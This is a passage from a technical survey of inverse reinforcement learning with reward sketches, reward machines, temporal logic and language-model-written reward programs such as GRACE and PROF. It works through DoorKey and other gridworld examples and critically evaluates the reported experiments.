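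The upper bound holds only once the number of demonstrations, n, passes a threshold, which rises as the smallest curvature falls. Ten demonstrations for the twelve holes in ObstructedMaze are probably far below that threshold. Even with enough demonstrations, the theorem doesn't cover holes inside conditions.

The formula also shows why demonstrations from a very consistent expert give imprecise estimates. If the expert stays dry 99% of the time, the curvature drops to about 0.01, and the designer needs nine times as many walks for the same precision. The designer would need fewer walks if the two routes were more closely matched. With ?w at 4.2 and a dry route four steps longer than the wet one, the expert would stay dry about 55% of the time. The curvature would then be close to 0.25, the highest it can be for a choice between two routes.

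### Choosing where the expert works

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into an algorithm for rewards that are weighted sums. The learner has a set of environments that share a reward but differ in how actions lead to new states. It first tries each environment to get an initial estimate, then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment with the most curvature in the directions where earlier demonstrations had the least.

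After enough rounds, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of these environments falls roughly as 1/n, and the number of environments doesn't affect the rate. In a new environment, an error remains if behaviour depends on a direction that is flat in all the others.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial tour was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn was after 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes, where every goal was walled off. The simulated expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the ordinary squares were worth the same.

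The same trick would break the ties in DoorKey. If a wall blocks the goal, an expert who values unlocking the door for its own sake still unlocks it, while one who only wants the goal doesn't. This test is less reliable with a human expert. The experts in the maze test were computed from a known reward, whereas a person who can't finish the task may stop, or carry on out of habit. If the intermediate rewards exist only to speed up training, the expert may have no preference about them to reveal.

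### When the model of the expert is wrong

All these calculations assume that the expert chooses in proportion to exp(total reward). A more general rule uses exp(b × total reward), where a larger b means a more consistent expert. Nine dry walks out of ten then give ?w = 2 + ln 9 / b:

| b | ?w |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3.1 |

The choice of b can change what an agent does. If the dry route is four steps longer than the wet one, an agent with ?w = 4.2 stays dry and one with ?w = 3.1 gets wet.

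Skalse and Abate point out that a wrong b is harmless in their setting. If the expert's b is 2 and the algorithm assumes 1, it can double every reward, which doesn't change how the reward ranks policies. The algorithm can't do this in the wet-tile sketch, which fixes the penalty for a step at 1, so the whole error goes into the inferred value of ?w. The three-line DoorKey sketch has the same problem because it fixes the reward for reaching the goal at 1. The full sketch avoids it because all its rewards are holes. Fixing one reward removes the ambiguity about scale, but the values inferred for the others then depend on the assumed b.

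A fixed number also lets the designer measure b by offering the expert two dry routes, one a step longer than the other. The expert should take the shorter one 62% of the time if b is 0.5, 73% if it is 1 and 88% if it is 2. This works only if the expert counts steps and is as consistent here as at the puddle.

Other mistakes about the expert can do more damage. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1. They show that if the algorithm assumes a slightly wrong discount factor, or slightly wrong rules for how the environment responds to actions, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the mistake. This is because of shaping. For example, a large shaping term that cancels at a discount factor of 0.99 doesn't cancel at 0.98, and the algorithm treats the remainder as a preference.

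Small errors in the observed policy can be even worse, with no guarantee that the inferred reward is within any distance below 1 of the true reward. For example, a reward may consist almost entirely of shaping, with one weak preference added. Reversing that preference hardly changes the expert's behaviour but reverses the ranking of policies.

These are worst cases over a very large set of rewards, and a sketch with a few holes can't express most of the shaping terms behind them. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set may help, provided it still contains the true reward. In the wet-tile example, one more wet walk per hundred moves the estimate only from 4.2 to 4.1. But the estimate is more sensitive where the curvature is low. If the expert gets wet just once in a hundred walks, one more wet walk moves it from 6.6 to 5.9.

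Some experimental evidence is less discouraging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of the expert can cause large errors but that better models reduce them. Skalse and Abate also focus mainly on finding out what a person really wants. Someone who only needs a reward that trains a good agent can accept wrong numbers, as long as they lead to the right behaviour.

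### Training on every reward that fits

Zhou and Li (2024) later took this more practical view in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishing between fitting the data and fitting the task. A reward fits the task if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. The reward that best explains the demonstrations may not fit the task, even when another that explains them slightly less well does.

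Their method, PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward), therefore considers all rewards whose fit is above some threshold. It repeats three steps:

1. A second agent, the antagonist, trains to do as well as it can under the current reward.
2. The main agent, the protagonist, trains on the same reward and also learns from the antagonist's attempts.
3. The reward changes to increase the antagonist's lead, with a penalty if its fit drops below the threshold.

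The protagonist ends up trying to keep its worst shortfall small. Suppose the data allow any ?w from 3 to 10, and the dry route is five steps longer than the wet one. If ?w is 3, the dry route scores 2 points less than the wet one. If ?w is 10, the wet route scores 5 points less than the dry one. An agent that takes the dry route five times in seven loses about 1.4 points on average at either value, and any other mixture loses more in its worst case. Inverse reward design would always take the dry route, because it plans for the worst plausible reward rather than the worst shortfall.

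Zhou and Li prove that this yields an acceptable policy if the set contains rewards that fit the task and clearly separate good policies from bad ones, and if some policy does nearly as well as possible under every reward in the set. They expect these conditions to hold more often when a task is either done or not done, as in DoorKey. On a 6 × 6 DoorKey grid with ten demonstrations, agents trained with PAGAR learned in fewer steps than those trained with the standard methods it builds on. PAGAR also did better than one of those methods with a single demonstration.

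These experiments used neural rewards. With a sketch, the fillings that fit about equally well would be a natural set to train on. Fillings A, B and C wouldn't conflict, since an agent that solves the task quickly and leaves the door open gets the top score under all three. But PAGAR returns an agent rather than a reward program, so a designer who wants to reuse the program still has to pick a filling. The threshold also needs tuning, because only one reward remains if it is too strict, and no policy can satisfy all the rewards together if it is too loose.

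### A procedure for checking the holes

The first check is to run the unfinished sketch on each demonstration and count how often each hole appears in the output. For ten flawless DoorKey runs, the counts are 10 for ?1, ?2 and ?4, and 0 for ?3 and ?5. A high count isn't enough to determine a hole's value, since ?1, ?2 and ?4 always appear together here. Running the sketch on a few artificial trajectories, including failures, shows which holes can appear without the others.

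Then profile the likelihood. Hold one hole at a series of values, refit all the others each time, and record how probable the demonstrations are under the best refit. The refitting is essential. If the designer varies ?4 alone, the fit may get worse quickly and make ?4 look well determined, but once ?2 and ?5 can adjust, the curve may be almost flat. For the wet tile, with no other holes to refit, the usual 95% cutoff gives these ranges:

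| Dry walks | Best value of ?w | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 4.2 | 2.5 to 7.1 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 4.2 | 4.0 to 4.4 |
| 10 of 10 | none | above about 3 |

(The last row uses the 5% calculation from the start of this section, because the usual cutoff is unreliable when there is no best value.)

In a small deterministic grid, the designer can compute the likelihood exactly despite the huge number of trajectories, by working backwards from the last step:

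V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp(r(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′)).

V is 0 after the last step, and its value at the start is the logarithm of the sum over all trajectories. The state has to include the program's counters. For larger tasks, the designer has to run the approximate fitting algorithm from several random starts.

Finally, request demonstrations that would bend the flat parts of the curve:

- If the fit keeps improving in one direction, make the expert's choice harder, for example by lengthening the dry route until the expert sometimes gets wet.
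- If two holes trade off, find a layout where one event can happen without the other.
- If an event never occurs, use a layout where it can, or ask the expert to start from a state just after a mistake.

When the expert has no real preference about a value, such as how to split the reward between the key and the door, it is better to set that value by hand, using the split that trains agents fastest.

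## Leaving conditions or the whole program open

Demonstrations often fail to determine even the reward values in a sketch, yet other methods leave more open, from time limits to the whole program. These methods need another source for the missing structure, usually stronger assumptions about the expert or a language model.

| What is open | Source of the structure | Data that fill the gaps | Search |
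|---|---|---|---|
| Time limits and thresholds in a formula | A person | Demonstrations, or the user's answers | Numerical optimisation, or questions |
| The formula's logic too | A search over short formulas | Near-optimal demonstrations and a known cost | Integer programming and counterexamples |
| The states of a reward machine | A search over small machines | The expert's action probabilities after every short history | Satisfiability solving |
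| The event labels too | The same search | The same probabilities | Satisfiability solving with chosen queries |
| The numbers in a model-written program | A language model | The model's own judgements of trajectories | Preference learning |
| The whole program | A language model | Demonstrations, sometimes with a task description | Repeated rewriting and scoring |

### Time limits and thresholds

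Temporal logic is a formal notation for statements about what happens over time. Its operators include F (eventually), G (always) and U (until), and in signal temporal logic each of them can carry a time interval. Parametric signal temporal logic replaces some of the constants with letters, which makes a formula into a kind of sketch. Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh (2022), in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, give this example:

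F_[0,τ] (robotAt(x, y))

The robot has to be at position (x, y) at some point in the next τ seconds. Setting τ = 15 and x = y = 0 gives the task of reaching a lamp in the corner of a grid within 15 seconds.

Suppose the lamp's position is known and three demonstrations reach it after 9, 11 and 12 seconds. Every τ of 12 or more fits them. A method that picks the tightest fit would return 12, but the expert may have been allowed a minute and walked at a normal pace. Mohammadinejad and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the values from the user's instruction or answers to follow-up questions.

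They use demonstrations to choose between formulas instead. For the instruction "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", their system generates nine candidate formulas. The user confirms that the order matters, which eliminates six. The system then looks for a formula that the full demonstration satisfies but its shorter beginnings don't, assuming the user would have stopped earlier if less had been enough. The resulting formula requires the robot to turn on the lamp within 15 seconds and pick up the purple cube within 10 seconds after that.

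A formula that is only true or false gives a sparse reward. Designers can get a denser one by computing the formula's robustness, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates it. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. Suppose `robotAt` means being within half a tile of the lamp, and an agent starts 12 tiles away and moves toward it at one tile per second. With τ = 15, the agent reaches the lamp, so the robustness is 0.5. With τ = 10, it gets no closer than 2 tiles, so the robustness is −1.5.

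*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses robustness but leaves nothing open. The user writes every formula, including its time limits, and the demonstrations determine where to place the reward. A demonstration that satisfies all the formulas adds reward along its whole path. One that violates a safety rule adds a penalty only at the states where the violation happens, so even poor demonstrations are useful if the formulas are right.

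### Learning the logic of a task

An efficient expert reveals more about a threshold than one that merely succeeds. Suppose a robot has to enter a charging zone in a corridor and come back, and the zone begins at an unknown distance ?a. The expert goes 5 metres and turns round. Success shows only that ?a is at most 5. But an expert taking the shortest route would turn round as soon as it reached the zone, so ?a must be 5.

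Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, turn this reasoning into equations. When the logic of the formula is fixed, their method looks for region boundaries that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for a locally best solution under constraints. The most important condition is

∇(cost) + λ · ∇(constraint) = 0,

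where ∇ is the slope with respect to the expert's position and λ is 0 unless the path touches the boundary. At 5 metres, the expert could shorten the path by turning earlier. The slope of the cost isn't 0 there, so λ can't be 0 either, and the boundary must be at 5. A deadline that the expert beats comfortably has no such effect on the path.

If the logic is open too, the learner can infer almost nothing from successful demonstrations alone, because a formula that is always true fits all of them. Many methods exclude such formulas with examples of failure, but asking someone to crash a robot or spill a drink can be unsafe. Chou and colleagues instead assume that they know what the expert minimises, such as path length, and how far from the minimum the expert may be. If the expert's path is 10 metres long and at most 5% longer than necessary, any path shorter than about 9.5 metres must fail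 the task.

The search alternates between guessing and checking, like Solar-Lezama's:

1. A solver proposes a formula of a given size that all the demonstrations satisfy.
2. A planner looks for a path that satisfies the formula but is too cheap to be a real solution.
3. If the planner finds one, it becomes an example of failure, and the solver has to propose a formula that excludes it.
4. If the planner finds none, the search ends. If the solver runs out of formulas, the permitted size increases by one.

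Say the task is to visit region 1 and then region 2. The solver might first propose "visit region 1 or region 2". The planner eliminates this formula by finding a path that visits only one region and is much shorter than the demonstration. "Visit both, in any order" is harder to eliminate. If region 1 is on the way to region 2, the shortest path is the same under this formula as under the correct one. A second demonstration, in which the expert goes out of the way to visit region 1 first, eliminates the any-order formula.

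Chou and colleagues prove that this search returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. The proof assumes a planner that always finds a lower-cost path when there is one. Their planner doesn't guarantee this for complicated robots, though it worked well in tests with a simulated robot arm and a quadrotor. The proof also assumes that the expert's movements are locally optimal and that the solver can express the true formula. The designer must specify how many basic propositions the formula may use. If the cost function is unknown, the method has to guess it, and the search may never end.

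The shortest consistent formula may still leave out a rule, such as avoiding a wet floor, if the expert never has a reason to go near it.

### Inferring the states of a reward machine

An expert who patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D has to remember which room comes next. From a certain cell in room B, an expert who has visited A heads for C, while one who hasn't heads for A. The environment is in the same state in both cases, so any reward machine that explains this behaviour must be in a different state after each history.

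*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) infers the whole machine from pairs of histories like this. The method requires a model of the environment, the event label for each environment state, and the expert's action probabilities after every history up to some length. It doesn't require observations of the rewards or the machine's states.

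The search uses a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. Each variable b_ikj is true if event k moves the machine from state i to state j. The conditions require that each event in each state lead to exactly one next state, and that two histories end in different states if the expert acts differently after them. The algorithm starts with a one-state machine and adds states until a solution exists. An ordinary IRL method then finds the rewards.

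The histories never need to be longer than |S| × u_max², where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is the maximum number of machine states. To prove this, Shehab and colleagues run the true machine and a candidate side by side in the environment. There are only |S| × u_max² combinations of environment state, true machine state and candidate state, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the part between the repeats leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combination. Any evidence against the candidate therefore already appears in histories up to that length.

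For the patrol task, with 16 cells and four machine states, the bound is 256 steps, but 6 were enough in practice. After the researchers added the condition that staying longer in a room makes no difference, the solver found six machines, all of them the true machine with its states renamed. The condition reduced the number of pairs of histories from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from 7 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

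The method only guarantees a machine that produces the same behaviour, and that machine can leave out important distinctions. In one test, a robot stacks blocks in a required order while avoiding a bad arrangement. If it succeeds, it receives 1 point per step forever. If it passes through the bad arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four states, the solver found more than 1,000 consistent machines. When they allowed three, it found a machine that uses the same state after success and after failure, so a reader can't tell from the states that one of these outcomes is a failure. This machine can still reproduce the expert's behaviour because an endless reward of 1 per step is worth 10 at the paper's discount factor of 0.9, and a machine can give that amount all at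 once on entry to the shared state.

DoorKey shows another limit. The environment's state already includes whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked, so an expert who just wants to reach the goal needs no further memory. The expert's behavior then depends only on the environment's current state, and the method returns a machine with one state. This machine can describe the goal, but it can't express the counters and stages that Zhou and Li's sketch uses to speed up training.

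#### Inferring the event labels as well

The designer can even leave the events open. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) adds variables that assign a label to each environment state, and the solver finds the labels and the machine together. The sufficient length is still |S| × u_max².

In the patrol task, the solver recovered both the machine and which cells belong to which room. It found 36 solutions, which differ only in how they name the labels and the machine's states. These names are arbitrary, so a person still has to work out that label 3 is the kitchen.

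This search takes much more time and memory. Histories of 9 steps formed about 414 million pairs, which took up 25 GB, and the search took two hours on a grid of 16 cells. A second version of the algorithm starts with shorter histories, then chooses which longer ones to ask about. It looks for pairs that about half of the remaining candidates send to the same machine state and the other half send to different states. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the answer eliminates about half of the candidates. This version needed 292,000 pairs and one hour. With 200 candidates in each comparison, 29 of 30 trials found the right answer by a length of 13 steps, whereas choosing pairs at random still left an average of 378 candidates.

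Both papers assume a finite set of environment states and an expert whose action probabilities are optimal for the standard objective that also rewards varied choices. They also assume these probabilities are known, even after histories that the expert would rarely produce. Ten flawless recordings provide far too little data to determine them. Shehab and colleagues point to an extension that tolerates errors in estimated probabilities, but only when the event labels are known.

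### Structure from a language model, numbers from its judgements

A language model can write a plausible reward program from a short description of a task, but it is less good at choosing the numbers. Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, therefore separate the two jobs. GPT-4 breaks the task into steps, lists what the robot should and shouldn't do in each, and writes a reward function with all its numbers as adjustable inputs. This function is effectively a reward sketch, but the method fills its holes without expert demonstrations. The language model ranks the agent's own attempts, and the method adjusts the numbers until the reward function ranks those attempts the same way.

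The fit uses a standard model of comparisons, which gives the probability that attempt i ranks above attempt j as

P(i above j) = exp(β R_i) / (exp(β R_i) + exp(β R_j)),

where R is the total reward and β is 0.9. In the task of opening a cabinet, the initial numbers paid so much for touching the handle that the robot learned to hold it without pulling. Suppose such an attempt earns 10 points for touching. Another attempt pulls the door open by 0.3 metres but loses its grip, so it earns 4 points for touching plus 0.3 × ?p for pulling. With ?p = 10, the second attempt scores 7, and the formula gives it only a 6% chance of ranking first. If the language model ranks it first anyway, ?p has to rise. At ?p = 30, the attempt scores 13 and the chance is 94%.

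As with flawless demonstrations, the fit keeps improving as ?p grows. Zeng and colleagues set limits on each number, and when several solutions remove equally many disagreements, they choose the one closest to the current values. The search uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which takes random steps through possible values and tends to stay where the fit is good.

When the two rankings agree but the robot still fails, the language model suggests which number to raise or lower. The method uses only the direction, and finds the size of the change by checking that the rankings still agree. In a chair-pushing task, the average success rate was 69% with the initial numbers, 74% with ranking alone, 76% with suggestions alone and 84% with both. These figures varied by 10 to 16 points between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

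Zeng and colleagues also compared their method with Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model rewrites complete reward functions after seeing how well agents trained on them perform. On a task with a robot hand and a door, Eureka used 1.28 million tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and never succeeded. The new method succeeded with fewer than 18,000. The comparison may be unfair to Eureka because its agents trained for only five rounds between revisions, and Zeng and colleagues note that visible progress often takes hundreds.

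Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R*, divide the work in a similar way but search more widely for the structure. They keep a population of reward functions, use a language model to modify them, and exchange modules between them. To fit the numbers, the language model writes several "critic" programs that compare pieces of trajectories. The critics vote, and only comparisons with a clear result become training data. This method also uses no expert demonstrations. Li and colleagues report better results than strong automated methods and human-designed rewards on a range of robot control tasks.

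Model-made labels take little effort to produce, and they can cover failures that an expert would never demonstrate. But the same model supplies both the program's structure and the rankings. If it gets the task wrong, the program and the rankings may well agree with each other, and the fit will look good. An expert's recording provides evidence from outside the model. Zeng and colleagues also describe each attempt to the model only by its features at the last step, so their method can't handle a task where the path matters, such as walking in an S shape.

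### GRACE: writing the whole program from demonstrations

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, return to demonstrations but leave everything open. A language model writes the entire reward function as Python code, including its numbers, and an evolutionary search improves it. The paper first appeared in 2025. The search scores a program r by

f(r) = E_expert[log D_r(s)] + E_other[log(1 − D_r(s))],

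where D_r(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)) is Fu and colleagues' discriminator, with code in place of the neural network. The first average covers states from the expert, and the second covers states from random or newly trained agents. Suppose π(a|s) is 0.5 everywhere. A program that gives 0 to every state has a fitness of −1.50, and one that gives 2 to the expert's states and −2 to the others has a fitness of −0.31. The maximum is 0, since both terms are logarithms of probabilities. The paper's graphs nevertheless show a fitness of 1.0, which it describes as giving every expert state a higher reward than every other state, so they presumably show accuracy instead.

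The method works in a loop:

1. The language model sees some of the demonstrations and writes an initial set of programs.
2. The search picks programs at random, favouring those with higher fitness. For each one, the language model sees the code, some states that it scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version.
3. The best programs survive, and step 2 repeats for up to 100 generations.
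4. An agent trains on the best program. Its attempts join the examples of non-expert behaviour, and the search resumes.

Step 4 exposes loopholes, because when an agent earns a high reward without behaving like the expert, the next program has to give the states it visited a lower score. Sapora and colleagues repeated step 4 ten times in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and skipped the resumed search in their other tests. If a program separates the states well but trains agents badly, the language model is also given whole expert trajectories and rewrites the program so that the reward rises steadily along them.

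The MuJoCo results are average totals under the environment's true reward, over five runs:

| Task | Trained on the true reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 | Adversarial IRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2106 | 1902 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2229 | 790 | 1982 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 6085 | 3871 | 5521 | 4308 |
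| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 5921 | 4772 | 6521 | 6512 |

GRACE clearly beats GAIL when GAIL has 10 demonstrations. When GAIL has 200, GRACE does slightly better on Hopper and Ant. On Walker, GRACE's results vary by about 600 points between runs, too much to tell which method is better. GRACE does worse on Humanoid, where GAIL reaches 6521. Sapora and colleagues suggest that language models have trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid body. Current models are much stronger than the two in the table, so this gap may have narrowed. The search took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task, enough for 100 generations of 20 programs.

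GRACE did better in BabyAI, a set of tasks in the same kind of grid world as DoorKey. With eight demonstrations per task, its agents always succeeded at opening two doors in order, while GAIL with 2,000 demonstrations succeeded 37% of the time. For 17 of the 20 tasks, though, the language model's training data may have included the environment's public code. Sapora and colleagues designed the other three to avoid this. Even agents trained on the true reward almost never solved two of these three, so the results on those two show little. In the third, where the agent has to find a key and open the door of the same colour, GRACE's agents succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

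The failures also show what demonstrations leave out. In the two-door task, GRACE often proposed programs that ignored the order in which the doors had to be opened. In BabyAI it treats only the last state of each demonstration as the expert's, and that state may look much the same whichever door the agent opened first. Sapora and colleagues say one example of the wrong order easily fixes this. But someone has to notice the problem before adding that example, whereas the designer of a sketch writes the order down at the start.

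A program is also not easy to understand just because it is code. The reward that GRACE wrote for Hopper refers to "feature 0" and "feature 5" without naming them. Its comments promise a "strong bonus" when feature 0 is negative, but the code does the opposite:

```
reward += min(0, state[0]) * 2.0
reward -= max(0, state[0]) * 2.0
reward -= max(0, -state[0]) * 0.5
```

These lines subtract 2.5 points if feature 0 is −1 and 2 points if it is +1, so the program penalises negative values slightly more than positive ones. It still trains a good agent, but someone who trusted the comments would misunderstand what it rewards.

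### PROF: choosing a program without further practice

GRACE finds weaknesses in its programs by training agents in the environment, which isn't possible when a designer has only a fixed set of recordings. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case with one expert trajectory and many unlabelled ones of unknown quality. A language model writes the structure of five candidate programs from a description of the task, and the expert trajectory is used to choose between them.

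A good program should score the expert above the other recordings, and also above copies of the expert's trajectory with random noise added. PROF measures this with a dominance score:

S = ½ × (share of other recordings at or below λ + share of noisy copies below λ).

For a single expert trajectory with a positive total, λ is 1.01 times that total, which allows for other recordings that are about as good. If 95% of the recordings and 80% of the noisy copies pass, the score is 0.875. The language model then explains why the best program is better than the worst, suggests improvements and writes five new versions.

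Sun and colleagues used the chosen programs to label standard sets of recordings with rewards, then trained agents offline on the labeled data. On nine locomotion datasets, the agents' scores totaled 725, compared with 713 for SEABO, a method that rewards similarity to the expert, and 692 for the true reward. On six maze datasets, the corresponding totals were 409, 401 and 378. The advantage over SEABO is small, but PROF also produces code that people can read and edit.

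More rewriting eventually made the agents worse. One round worked best for locomotion and two for the mazes. Sun and colleagues think later rounds run out of information and start to exploit the score.

A useless program can get a perfect score. Suppose a program gives 1 point per step whatever the agent does. If the expert's trajectory lasts 1,000 steps and no recording is longer, every total is at most 1,000, while λ is 1,010. All the recordings and noisy copies pass, so the program gets a perfect score of 1. A language model is unlikely to write this program, but the example shows how much PROF relies on the model to propose sensible ones.

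### Weighing less structure against more

The main argument for leaving more of the program open is that it saves the designer work. Zhou and Li's sketch for ObstructedMaze required detailed knowledge of the task and a lot of code, while a language model can draft a program in a minute. A search can also find structure that the designer missed.

These methods do not clearly make fewer assumptions. Chou and colleagues need to know the expert's cost function and how close to optimal the expert is. Both reward machine methods need the expert's exact probabilities, and the methods based on language models rely on whatever the model has learned about similar tasks. Those assumptions can be harder to check than a line of code a designer wrote on purpose.

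The argument for fixing more of the program is strongest when there are few demonstrations. A DoorKey machine with three states and six events, counting "nothing relevant" as an event, has 18 combinations of state and event. Each combination can lead to any of the three states, so there are 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, possible machines before anyone chooses a reward. A flawless run uses only five of the combinations. Even with those five fixed, 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, machines treat the demonstrations identically. They differ in what happens when the agent drops the key or closes the door, which an untrained agent does all the time. Preferring small machines or short formulas narrows the choice, but the designer may not want the smallest or shortest one.

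Fixing the structure also makes constraints easier to enforce. In a sketch, the designer can require in advance that picking up and dropping the key never yields a net gain in reward. Some rules of this kind, such as the condition about staying longer in a room, can also be given to a satisfiability solver or an integer program. If a language model rewrites the program hundreds of times, the designer can put the rule in the prompt but has to check that every version follows it.

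For most tasks with a handful of demonstrations, a reasonable compromise is to let a language model draft the structure and then treat the draft as a sketch. For example, GRACE's program for setting a timer on an Android phone gives a reward of 0.2 for opening the right tab, up to 0.7 more as the digits match, and 100 when the time is correct. Because episodes last at most 20 steps, an agent can't get more reward by stopping one digit short than by finishing, but the fitness function doesn't require programs to have this property. A designer could keep the code, replace the three numbers with holes, add the property as a constraint and fit the holes to demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suggest something similar for parts that are hard to program, such as recognising a cat in an image. The language model would write the logic and leave the hard part to a small neural network trained on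 the demonstrations.

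## Testing the completed reward program

A completed program can fit the demonstrations, satisfy every constraint and still produce a poor agent, whether a person or a language model wrote its structure. The basic test is to train agents on the program and score them on a separate measure. Zhou and Li used the default reward, averaged over many attempts, and plotted it against the number of frames, or steps the agents had taken in the environment.

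The average combines how often the agent reaches the goal with how many steps it takes. According to *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), DoorKey allows 10 × size² steps per attempt, which is 640 on an 8 × 8 grid. An average of 0.8, a threshold Zhou and Li use in several tests, could come from an agent that always reaches the goal but takes about 142 steps, many more than it needs, or from one that needs only 30 steps but fails one attempt in six. Reporting the success rate and the number of steps separately would distinguish the two.

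### Comparing the program with other methods

Zhou and Li first fitted their programs with ten demonstrations per task, on an 8 × 8 DoorKey grid, a small KeyCorridor and a two-room ObstructedMaze. On all three, their agents reached high average returns in fewer frames than agents trained on the default reward. Their frame counts include the fitting, since their algorithm trains the agent while it fits the holes. The 2022 method also reached high returns in fewer frames than the default reward. On the two harder tasks, the baselines included AGAC, an exploration algorithm that had the best published results on those tasks at the time.

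In the 2022 paper, GAIL and GAN-GCL, another adversarial method that learns a neural reward, scored close to zero on all three tasks when trained on the same ten demonstrations.

This comparison heavily favours the sketch. GAIL has to learn from ten demonstrations that keys and doors matter, while the sketch's designer has already written this into the program. The ObstructedMaze program can even look up which box held the key to a particular door. The result therefore shows that ten demonstrations and a good program beat ten demonstrations alone, which is useful to a designer who can write the program. It doesn't show that the fitting algorithm is better than GAIL's. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary IRL method that receives the same event counts as features, but neither paper includes one. GAIL might also improve with more data, as it did in the GRACE experiments.

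Counting frames also leaves out the designer's time and the computation used to score 16 programs in every round. Zhou and Li plotted only the better of their two kinds of agent. If they chose it from the same runs that they plotted, the curves somewhat overstate its performance.

### Filling the holes at random

To find out how much the fitted numbers contribute, a designer can keep the program and replace them with random ones. Zhou and Li drew three fillings per task that satisfied the constraints, then trained agents on them in the larger environments:

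| Task | Zhou and Li, 2021 | Zhou and Li, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 16 × 16 | Better than the default reward, worse than the learned filling | Same order, with a large gap to the learned filling |
| KeyCorridor, larger version | Needed more frames than the default reward | No progress |
| ObstructedMaze, nine rooms | Competitive at first, then declining | Not reported |

The gap between the default reward and a random filling measures what the structure and constraints contribute, and the gap between a random filling and the learned one measures what the numbers contribute. Both gaps are positive in DoorKey. In KeyCorridor, the structure with random numbers does worse than the default reward, so performance depends almost entirely on the numbers.

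The way Zhou and Li drew the fillings may exaggerate this. They ran only the part of the algorithm that penalises constraint violations, and this penalty is flat once all the constraints hold. Nothing then pushes the search further into the permitted region, so many draws probably end up just inside its edge. In KeyCorridor, the program rewards the nth door only if n × (?5 − ?8) < ?2, and one of the constraints is ?5 − ?8 ≤ ?2. If a draw falls near the edge of that constraint, with ?5 − ?8 at 0.20 and ?2 at 0.21, the program rewards only the first door, and the agent gets little help with exploring. A person would be unlikely to choose these numbers. The hand-set values from the earlier KeyCorridor experiment did train agents with some success, so they are a harder and more informative baseline than random ones.

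The decline in ObstructedMaze did not occur with the learned filling. Zhou and Li don't explain it, but one would expect it if the agents first learned to explore and then found a behavior that gave more reward than finishing the task. A designer who stopped training early would have missed the decline.

### Using fewer demonstrations

One demonstration worked about as well as ten in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where the target was an average of 0.8. This remained true when Zhou and Li (2022) weakened or removed the constraints, so the constraints probably weren't making up for the nine missing demonstrations.

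The papers report different results on ObstructedMaze. In the 2021 paper, performance drops sharply with fewer than six demonstrations, which Zhou and Li attribute to the harder task. In the 2022 paper, a single demonstration was enough to reach an average of 0.7. The lower threshold may hide some loss of quality, but the change of algorithm could also matter, because the neural reward that guides the 2022 fitting assigns a value to every step, including steps that no expert took.

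It is not very surprising that one recording can be enough, because the program's events are the same in every layout of the grid. The layout changes with each attempt, so a neural reward has to learn what the layouts have in common. Zhou and Li also point out that such efficiency is not unusual in IRL, since GAIL needs few demonstrations for some control tasks.

Neither paper reports running the whole fitting algorithm on recordings of an agent that moves at random. This control would be useful because, if one demonstration works as well as ten, the algorithm might work as well without any. If the resulting program trained agents as well as one fitted to expert demonstrations, the expert would have contributed nothing. The random fillings suggest that demonstrations do matter for KeyCorridor, but they are a less direct test because they differ from the fitted programs in more than the lack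 of demonstrations. In those tests, the program stayed fixed while a new agent trained in a larger environment.

### Weakening the constraints

Zhou and Li tried removing the symbolic constraint and, separately, weakening it to constrain only the signs. In the weaker version, the penalty for dropping an unused key still had to be negative but no longer had to cancel the reward for picking it up.

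| Task | Constraint | 2021 result | 2022 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | None | As good as the default reward, in about as many frames | High return, but slower than with the full constraint |
| KeyCorridor | None | Not reported | No high return |
| KeyCorridor | Signs only | Faster than the default reward, but less stable than with the full constraint | As good as with the full constraint, and faster |
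| ObstructedMaze | None | Not reported | No high return |
| ObstructedMaze | Signs only | Not reported | About as good as with the full constraint |

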